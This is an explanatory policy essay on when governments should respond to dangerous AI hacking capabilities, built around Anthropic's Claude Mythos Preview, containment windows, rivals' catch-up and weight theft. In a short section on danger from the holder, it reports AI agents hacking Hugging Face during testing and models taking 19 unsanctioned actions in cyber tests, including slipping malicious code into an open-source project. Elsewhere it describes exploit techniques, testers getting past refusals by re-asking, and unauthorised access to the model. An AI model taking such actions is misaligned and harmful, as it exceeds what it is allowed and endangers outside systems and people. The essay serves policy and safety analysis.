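# Fragmented and centralised AI development, and when governments should respond to dangerous capabilities

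## The question and the two arguments about it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train most of them. These companies cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so they test it. Sometimes the tests reveal a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if people misused the model or its developer lost control of it. The company then has to decide who may use the model, and the national government has to decide whether to leave that choice to the company.

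Anthropic was in this position in the spring of 2026. Its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests. Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it for an attack overnight and had one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model for this skill, which came with general gains in coding and reasoning. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, and no rival had shown a model that could do the same.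 These are the company's own figures, but UK AISI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, also judged the model's hacking skill a "step up" from its competitors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

A developer whose model has a dangerous capability is a holder of it, whether or not the model is on sale. Anthropic chose containment, which means keeping the capability from everyone the holder has not approved. It approved about fifty organisations to use Mythos Preview to repair important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is staged access, in which vetted users, usually defenders, get a model first and others get it later or never. OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of machine-written fake news, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that the industry scoffed. By September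 2026, Google was also keeping its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

How much containment achieves depends on two lengths of time. The containment window runs from the day the first holder gains the capability to the day someone without approval can use it. It can end when a thief copies the model, or when another developer builds an equally capable one and sells it to anyone. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, ends it permanently because nobody can recall the copies. Defence time is how long those at risk need to protect themselves, for instance by patching software or replacing encryption. A patch protects people only once they install it, and organisations have for years taken weeks or months to do so, according to Just Security.

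Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses a closely related idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. This buffer can start earlier than the containment window because it begins once people can clearly forecast the capability, perhaps before any model has it.

### What a national government can do

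A state response is any action by a national government, as opposed to one of the US states. The mildest is receiving a briefing from a developer. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the federal government. The article said it was unclear whether the government was accepting Anthropic's offer to help it evaluate the model.

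Testing goes a step further, because officials examine the model themselves. Unless a law compels it, testing depends on the holder's consent. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, relayed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give UK AISI their new models to test. A government can also warn the public and organise defence, which in Toner's sketch includes teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what is coming, paying for new security tools and planning the recovery from a large attack. None of these measures restricts what the holder can do.

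A government can restrict a model by delaying its release, limiting who can use it or ordering its withdrawal. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026, and the company withdrew both because complying in any narrower way was too complex. The most extreme option is for the government to take over development. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, cite a proposal by the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States should eventually forbid private companies from working on the most transformative systems and run its own project.

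Someone who opposes "intervention" may be thinking of a ban, while a supporter may want only a briefing and a test. The two arguments below are easier to judge with the full range of measures in mind.

### The argument that containment is enough

Spelled out in full, the case for leaving the matter to the holder goes like this:

1. One developer holds the capability, and no other will gain it before defenders are ready.
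2. The holder is able to keep the capability in. Nobody steals the model, and approved users neither leak it nor abuse it.
3. The holder is willing to keep it in, even when that costs sales.
4. The containment window lasts longer than the defence time, and defenders make use of it.
5. Therefore those at risk will have protected themselves before any attacker has the capability, and the government has no need to intervene.

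The Mythos case gives this some support. Anthropic withheld the model without being ordered to and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to defenders of software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) want a more capable government, but in *The Next Mythos Moments* they acknowledge that a few weeks' lead might have been all the defenders needed.

But the conclusion is only that intervention is unnecessary, and an unnecessary test does little damage. The case for keeping the government out also requires that intervention does harm. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, gives the best reason to think so. Companies that maintain software want its flaws found and fixed. Governments want that too, but they also keep some flaws secret to spy or attack through them. They are therefore the only legitimate actors with a motive to leave the world's software less secure, and a panicked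 public would hand them control of the best tool for finding software flaws.

This is a strong objection to letting officials alone decide who may use such a model, but a much weaker one to telling them that it exists. Ball does not accept the argument from containment as it stands. He expects other US companies to match Mythos soon, and he wants the state to have a role with defined limits and published tests. Its role in May 2026 was informal. By his account, the White House had no particular legal authority when it refused to allow a wider release to infrastructure providers.

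### The argument that the window is the time to prepare

The opposing argument starts from the same window and treats it as a deadline:

1. The capability will spread, whatever its first holder does.
2. What a government will need by then (people who can test models, legal powers, defences in place) takes a long time to build.
3. Once the capability is out, some of those measures come too late and others no longer work at all.
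4. The holder has reasons to misjudge both the danger and the length of the window.
5. Therefore the government has to prepare during the window, and cannot rely on the holder to say when.

Toner explains why spread is hard to stop. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that takes a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. The ability to hack a power grid is one such fixed level, so keeping it from everyone indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls on hardware as the hardware needed gets cheaper. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) likewise predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

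The claim about long preparation is stronger for some dangers than for others. Software makers can patch in weeks if they hurry. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, and a government that started on them only after a model had learned to design pathogens would probably not finish within the window. Building the institutions is slow as well. Ball puts CAISI's budget at less than $10 million and doubts that any US agency could handle even the current testing work. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, compares politics to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, so this criticism of the state's slowness comes from a holder.

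An open-weight release is the clearest example of how measures can stop working, because no later order can undo it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* adds that no regulator could have compelled Anthropic to hold its model back, which left the public "relieved" rather than protected. The next company to find such a capability might sell the model at once, even with the same test results.

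A holder might misjudge because it has money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how, in September 2026, both companies were trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. A company also knows very little about its rivals' unreleased models, and its estimate of the window depends on them. It may also keep quiet because it fears the government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that executives who found a dangerous biological capability might hesitate to report it after seeing how abruptly the US government had treated Mythos.

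On the other side, there is evidence that a holder can show restraint when restraint is expensive. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, and announced this less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Yet the holders themselves do not want to rely only on restraint. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that no company could meet the challenge alone.

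Governments misjudge too. In June 2026 the US administration set up a voluntary testing process, banned access to Mythos less than two weeks later and lifted the ban by the end of the month. The company's bias is therefore a good reason for a government to have its own information, but a weaker reason to trust the government's verdict over the company's. Governments may also need to prepare without needing to forbid anything. Winter and Bullock want them to build up testing, reporting channels and flexible powers now so that they can put off heavy regulation until they know whether they need it. Most of the measures that the second argument supports are at the mild end of the range, where Ball's objection is weakest.

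### What fails when others are close behind

The case for containment is weakest at its first premise, that a dangerous capability has only one holder. In the Mythos case, this was doubtful from the start. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wrote in November that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

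Under fragmented development, many independent developers work at or near the frontier, and each decides alone what to build and release. The window can therefore close even if the first developer to hold a capability does everything right. It can also stay open after a second developer gains the capability. OpenAI reportedly meant to give its model only to a small set of companies, in which case two developers would have been containing the same capability. But the window then lasts only as long as every holder contains it. The premises about ability and willingness must be true of all of them at once, and the first company's good record is no evidence that they are true of the others.

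### Danger from spread and danger from the holder

Both arguments, as stated, concern danger from spread, which arises when a capability reaches outsiders. A dangerous capability can also do harm without leaving its holder, and this danger from the holder takes several forms.

The holder, or someone on its staff, might misuse the model. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, remarked that a private company now had powerful means of breaking into almost every well-known piece of software. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used them to attack anyone, but containment would not stop it from doing so.

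The holder might also lose control of the model, since its staff may use it even while it is contained. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its staff were "heavily" using Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that companies had often not applied safeguards to internal use. Models have also misbehaved before public release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. An Anthropic spokesperson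 acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

Another concern is excessive power, because anyone who alone can break into most software also chooses whom to help defend. In the spring of 2026, European governments were already asking why a private American company was making that choice for them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction for states, treating the spread of AI hackers to rogue actors and one country's bid for dominance as separate threats with separate remedies.

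A containment window addresses only the danger from spread. Toner says she does not offer her adaptation buffer as a solution to AI systems escaping human control. Patching does help a little with both loss of control and excessive power, because neither a runaway model nor a dishonest employee can exploit a repaired flaw. But a longer window makes the danger from excessive power worse, because one organisation spends longer as the only one with the capability.

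The useful government responses therefore differ. A ban on release slows the spread of dangerous capabilities but leaves the model running inside the company, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticise release-based policies for missing the risk from that internal use. Amodei has asked Congress to require companies to give inspectors access to their internal work, a measure aimed directly at this risk. A government that took over development would hold the model itself, with the same dangers of misuse and loss of control, and would have the motive Ball describes for keeping flaws secret.

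## Estimating who else is close and how long the window lasts

A holder cannot look up how long its containment window will last. It has to make an estimate, and a government that wants to check that estimate needs one of its own. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the capability by a test that a model either passes or fails.
2. Run the test on the models that rivals have released.
3. Find out what rivals' unreleased models can do.
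4. Estimate when the next developer will have a model that passes, and when someone will publish an open-weight model that passes.

The open-weight date is only the latest possible end of the window, since theft or a rival's open sale can end it sooner.

### Choosing the test

"Can break into most software" is too vague a capability to put a date on. Hacking takes at least two skills, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI treats these skills separately because an attacker needs both and a model can be much better at one than the other.

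UK AISI has built a test called The Last Ones that covers a whole attack on a simulated company network (a "range") of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over all of it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

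The range is easier to attack than a real target. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that the range has no defensive software and nobody defending the network, and that the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. A model that finishes the range can therefore attack a small, badly defended company once it has a way in. How it would do against a well-defended bank is unknown.

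ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests only exploit writing. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets towards arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program the attacker chooses on the victim's machine.

A test also needs a pass mark, which depends on the attacker. A criminal gang can use a model against ten small firms and be content with one success, but a spy with a single chance at a guarded target needs a model that works nearly every time. Estimators should set the pass mark and the token budget before looking at rivals' results, because otherwise they can too easily choose whichever values give the window they hoped for.

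The test has to stay the same once it is chosen. Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which track whatever the best model can do at the time, from fixed-capability targets, which track one level of ability. The containment window concerns a fixed level. A holder whose own models keep improving may stay six months ahead of everyone for years, but that lead does nothing to contain the older capability.

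### Testing the models that rivals have released

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. By this test, Anthropic was the only developer with the capability for a few weeks at most. The institute concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

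Later results include some for open-weight models from China. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the range results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and compared it with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking the month before.

| Model | Weights | Results published | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | April 2026 | 0 |
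| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | closed | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | closed | May 2026 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | July 2026 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | open | July 2026 | 1 |

The tie between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is less exact than it looks. The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the older one's score and also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Both models appeared in April, so at the usual rate of progress OpenAI was perhaps four or five months behind. The 90% confidence intervals are wide and overlap,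 at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

Some early comparisons missed this gap because they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored too close to the maximum for a difference to show. Anyone who relied on these comparisons would have concluded that the rival had fully caught up.

By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. They were tested with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with safeguards on, so their release did not necessarily end the window. Whether it did depends on how well each company's safeguards hold and on what each new holder chooses to offer.

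### Were smaller models already able to do it?

One objection is that cheap models anyone can download find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. If that is true, there was never a window, and most of this work is pointless.

The best-known evidence comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, who works at AISLE, a company that builds AI security tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer. He gave small, cheap models flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

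But Fort gave the models only the function that contained the flaw, so they did not have to search FreeBSD for it. He told them that the function handled login data arriving over the network and that a particular length value came from the incoming message, then asked them to look for security problems. The flaw is that the function copies as many bytes as that value specifies without checking that they fit, so the prompt led the models very nearly to the right variable. The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* says they had even more help, including a description of the flaw to look for, but Fort's own account of the FreeBSD prompt does not include such a description. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview wrote its attack on FreeBSD autonomously, whereas Fort says plainly that his tests do not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

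A reader then noticed that one of the small models also reported the flaw in the repaired version of the code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. All six reported the flaw in the original code every time, but only one cleared the repaired code every time, and four wrongly reported the flaw there in at least two of the three runs. When a model reports the flaw in both versions, its reports are little evidence of whether the flaw is present.

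The small models did worse on the harder parts. Only one of eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and one of the others classified the code as sound. The FreeBSD flaw was also hard to exploit, because the attack needed over 1,000 bytes and the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 messages. None of the small models proposed this when Fort explained the constraint to them. Several proposed other workarounds, which he did not test.

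In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar repeated the search under more realistic conditions, running AISLE's published scanning program over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. On the first pass both models missed the flaw, and one cited a safety check that the code does not contain. Both did much better on repeated runs, with one catching the flaw in all 17 repeats on the relevant file and the other's finding surviving review in 11 of 14. False alarms were the bigger problem. The first full scan produced 30 confirmed "findings", of which only one was a real defect, and it was not the one clearbluejar was looking for. Adding a stage in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 findings to 5. The exercise cost about $12.

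Even in this test, the tester knew which part of FreeBSD to search. AISLE's *System Over Model* claims that its program found new FreeBSD bugs without being told where to look, and that the maintainers confirmed them. AISLE is a vendor describing its own product, but its account fits other evidence. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

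The skill of finding flaws had largely spread before April 2026, although Mythos Preview was better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones. A holder that defined its capability as "finding flaws" would therefore have been measuring a window that had already closed. The skill of turning flaws into working attacks had not spread.

### Working out what rivals have not released

Released models show where rivals were some months ago. Estimating where they are now first requires a list of developers that could plausibly have an equally capable model in-house. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple theoretical model that helps to draw up this list.

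Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and *p* the performance of the resulting model. Then *p* = *f*(*i*), where *f* depends on the price of hardware, which determines how many calculations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms, which determines how much performance those calculations yield. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* each year. The number of calculations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 the number of calculations needed to reach a given accuracy at recognising images halved every nine months.

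This improvement has two effects:

- **The access effect.** Hold performance fixed, and the money needed to reach it falls. More developers can afford it each year.
- **The performance effect.** Hold the money fixed, and the performance it buys rises. Every developer gets a better model for the same budget.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold, and three developers spend very different amounts: a very large company, a mid-sized company and a lone enthusiast. At first none of them reaches the threshold. As efficiency improves, performance rises for all three, and the largest company crosses first because its spending had already put it ahead. Further improvement brings the mid-sized company over the threshold, and eventually the enthusiast. By then the largest company has moved further ahead and may have reached another dangerous capability that the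 others are years away from. Large investors therefore reach dangerous capabilities first, but their lead does not stop those capabilities from spreading.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares the same improvements and that nobody can use a model trained by somebody else. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret, both of which widen their lead. Selling access to a model or publishing its weights narrows that lead, since users get the performance without paying for the training.

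A list of developers who may be close to a dangerous capability should start with those that have the most computing power. The list should be longer where a small specialised model can be dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of the language model GPT-3, and similar biological tools might help someone design a weapon. The list should also be longer where performance has a ceiling, beyond which a better model has no more practical use, because the leader stops there and the others catch up.

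Finding out what the developers on the list have is harder. A holder cannot test a rival's private model, but a government institute can if the rival agrees, and UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment. Without such a test, an estimator has to rely on trends and rumours, such as the report in April that OpenAI was finalising a similar model.

UK AISI measures a trend that can help estimate when a rival will reach a capability threshold. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. If a rival's best public model handles tasks a quarter as long as the threshold requires, the rival needs two doublings, which would take 16 months at the older rate and about 9 at the newer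 one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and did so well on the institute's longest tasks that it could no longer tell how far ahead they were.

Counting only launches can also miss advances in capability. The institute's estimate of the frontier moved because of a newer version of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had already announced. A rival could cross the threshold in the same way, without any public event.

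### How several rivals shorten the wait

Suppose the estimator has a list of rivals and a rough idea of how far away each one is. A simple calculation with invented inputs illustrates why the number of rivals matters.

If each of *n* independent rivals is 12 months away on average and faces a constant hazard, the average wait for the first arrival is 12/*n* months, because the monthly chances add up. A constant hazard means that a rival's chance of arriving in the next month is the same however long it has been trying. The average wait is therefore 12 months for one rival, 6 for two and 3 for four.

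The average length of the window makes the holder's position look safer than it is. With four rivals, there is a 28% chance that at least one reaches the capability within the first month, compared with 8% for a single rival. A defence plan that takes three months would be too late in 63% of cases, because the first of the four rivals would already have the capability.

Real rivals are not independent, because they buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. One new idea can bring several of them over the threshold together, and a shortage of chips can delay them all. This makes the average wait longer than 12/*n* months. In the extreme case, where all four rivals always arrive on the same day, the average wait is still 12 months, the same as with one rival, but the holder then faces four new holders at once.

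A developer that began a large training run five months ago is closer now than it was then, but a constant hazard also treats developers as memoryless. If each of four rivals were certain to arrive between month 9 and month 15, with every date equally likely, the first would arrive after 10.2 months on average, rather than the 3 months implied by a constant hazard with the same 12-month average for each rival. Additional rivals shorten the window a great deal when nobody knows where they stand, but only a little when their schedules are well known. That alone makes information about unreleased models valuable.

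Some rivals are also closer than others, and the length of the wait depends mostly on the nearest one. If the hazard is still constant but one rival is on average 3 months away, one 12 and one 24, the average wait until the first of them catches up is 2.2 months. Without the nearest rival, it would be 8 months. In April 2026, OpenAI had a comparable model almost ready, so the exact number of developers further back made little difference to when a second developer would have the capability.

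### How falling costs bring in the rest

The access effect can be used to estimate when a developer with a given budget could train the same model. Again as an illustration, suppose the first holder's training run cost $1 billion and efficiency improves by the same factor every year. The wait in years is then ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| What the next developer can spend | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
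|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

Two past cases give the 3-fold rate some support. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly 4-fold a year. They also cite a company that claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, or about 3-fold a year. The 6-fold and 60-fold rates are assumptions, included to show how much the answer depends on the rate.

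The bottom row shows the time until a developer with $10 million can train the model from scratch. An open-weight release could come sooner, because the developers of leading open-weight models can spend more than that. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. For a company that can spend half of what the leader spent, the wait is months, as the top row shows. And if a leading company publishes its own weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, nobody has to wait for costs to fall.

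Followers may also save money through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, part of Kimi K3's ability came from Anthropic's training budget, and the table overstates the wait for a developer that distils.

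### How far behind open-weight models have been

Measuring the lag directly avoids guessing about budgets. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched each open-weight model with the closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the long network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured for models released between January and September 2025.

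The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the range cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, however. Safeguards did little to stop the testers, who usually asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task.

These lags describe how long it took to match models from before Mythos Preview. AISI says they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the April 2026 jump as quickly. If the same lags did hold, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November.

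Kimi K3 provides a first check on how long the window lasts, and the result depends on the test. It completed the range once in ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If one complete run in ten counts as a pass, the window closed even faster than the measured lags implied. This counts from the announcement, but the window opened earlier, on the unknown day when Anthropic first had such a model. However, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. Judged by exploit writing, the window was still open in July.

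The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and found much the same. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the first success by an open-weight model on Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on that set. Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set, which involves open-ended research on real targets.

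The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 might do well on general tests but be weaker at writing exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If Kimi K3 was trained on the answers of Anthropic's public models, it would have seen few examples of that skill. This is a guess, since the same results would appear if Moonshot had copied nothing and exploit writing were one of the last skills to emerge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months, but this is a poor estimate of the lag on a particular capability because, as Kimi K3 shows, one model's position can vary widely from skill to skill.

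Forecasts made in June were in a similar range. According to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027, counting from 2 June) and noted that they might release them without safeguards.

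By July, at least OpenAI and Moonshot had models that could finish the range, so the forecast was too slow for that one test. The forecast that "many" companies would have the full set of skills, including exploit writing, was neither confirmed nor refuted. A government would have done better to plan for the early end of the forecast, because being ready a few months too soon does far less harm than being a few months late.

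### Starting the clock earlier

All these estimates start when some developer has the capability. Toner's adaptation buffer instead runs from the first clear forecast of the capability until it is widely available. In her view, developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while and holding back open-weight equivalents for some months or years, and researchers can lengthen it with better forecasts, which would start it sooner.

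Toner's example of a better forecast is the uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun and that defensive work should begin too, even though no model clearly had the capability yet.

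For hacking, extending the trend would have given too late a date. UK AISI's February 2026 estimate showed rapid progress, but it was internal, so outsiders could not plan around it. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. If so, even a planner who knew the trend would have expected a model like it around November 2026, and would have lost seven months of preparation before anyone outside Anthropic knew about the jump.

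The buffer can also shrink if models already in circulation become more capable. Toner worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes them much better at hacking. The small-model experiments provide a modest example, since clearbluejar removed most of the false alarms by adding one stage to the program around the model, without changing the model itself. Someone who tested an open-weight model in July and found that it failed would have to test it again whenever better tools for running it appeared.

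## Testing whether the laboratory can keep the capability in

A forecast of rivals' progress estimates how long the containment window could last if the capability doesn't leak from the laboratory that holds it. But a thief can copy the model's weights (its trained parameters), someone can misuse an approved partner's account, an employee can pass on what they know, users can bypass the safeguards, and a rival can train on the model's answers. The model can also attack outsiders during a test. Between April and July 2026, containment failed both through misused access and through the models' own actions.

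### Stolen weights and the five security levels

Anyone who obtains a model's weights and has enough computing power can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the laboratory cannot take the weights back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal them, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

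The size of the weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, which gives the defender time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to stretch covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A strict cap is easier to apply to a contained model, because serving fifty organisations takes much less output than serving millions of customers.

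RAND grades a laboratory's protection by the strongest attacker it can probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run over 100 a year |
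| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their few top-priority operations |

At SL2, the laboratory keeps the weights only on servers and monitors every copy. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. SL4 adds isolated storage and the hardware cap on output. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for SL5, draws on US government rules for rooms that hold classified information.

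It is hard to find out which level a laboratory has reached. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) claimed that no company met SL3, and suggested that companies might need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to reach the top levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and added that nobody says this publicly.

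Developers publish security targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose framework calls for roughly SL2 once a model gives a certain amount of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research to a certain degree, but says the whole field has to adopt it. This developer follows RAND's goals but not its specific measures, so an outsider cannot use RAND's list to check whether the developer has met its target. Other protections may be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures.

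If the talk's estimate is right, a typical laboratory can stop ordinary criminals and might stop an organised gang, but probably cannot stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Such a service has good reason to want a model that can break into most software.

Signs of theft would include unexplained traffic from the machines that store the weights, unexplained logins, and a copy of the model turning up elsewhere. The holder and its cloud provider can see the first two, while an intelligence agency might be the first to spot a copy abroad. A lack of these signs is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

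### Partners' accounts and insiders

According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member's position as an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in, and the group reportedly still had access when the story came out (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. The group supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

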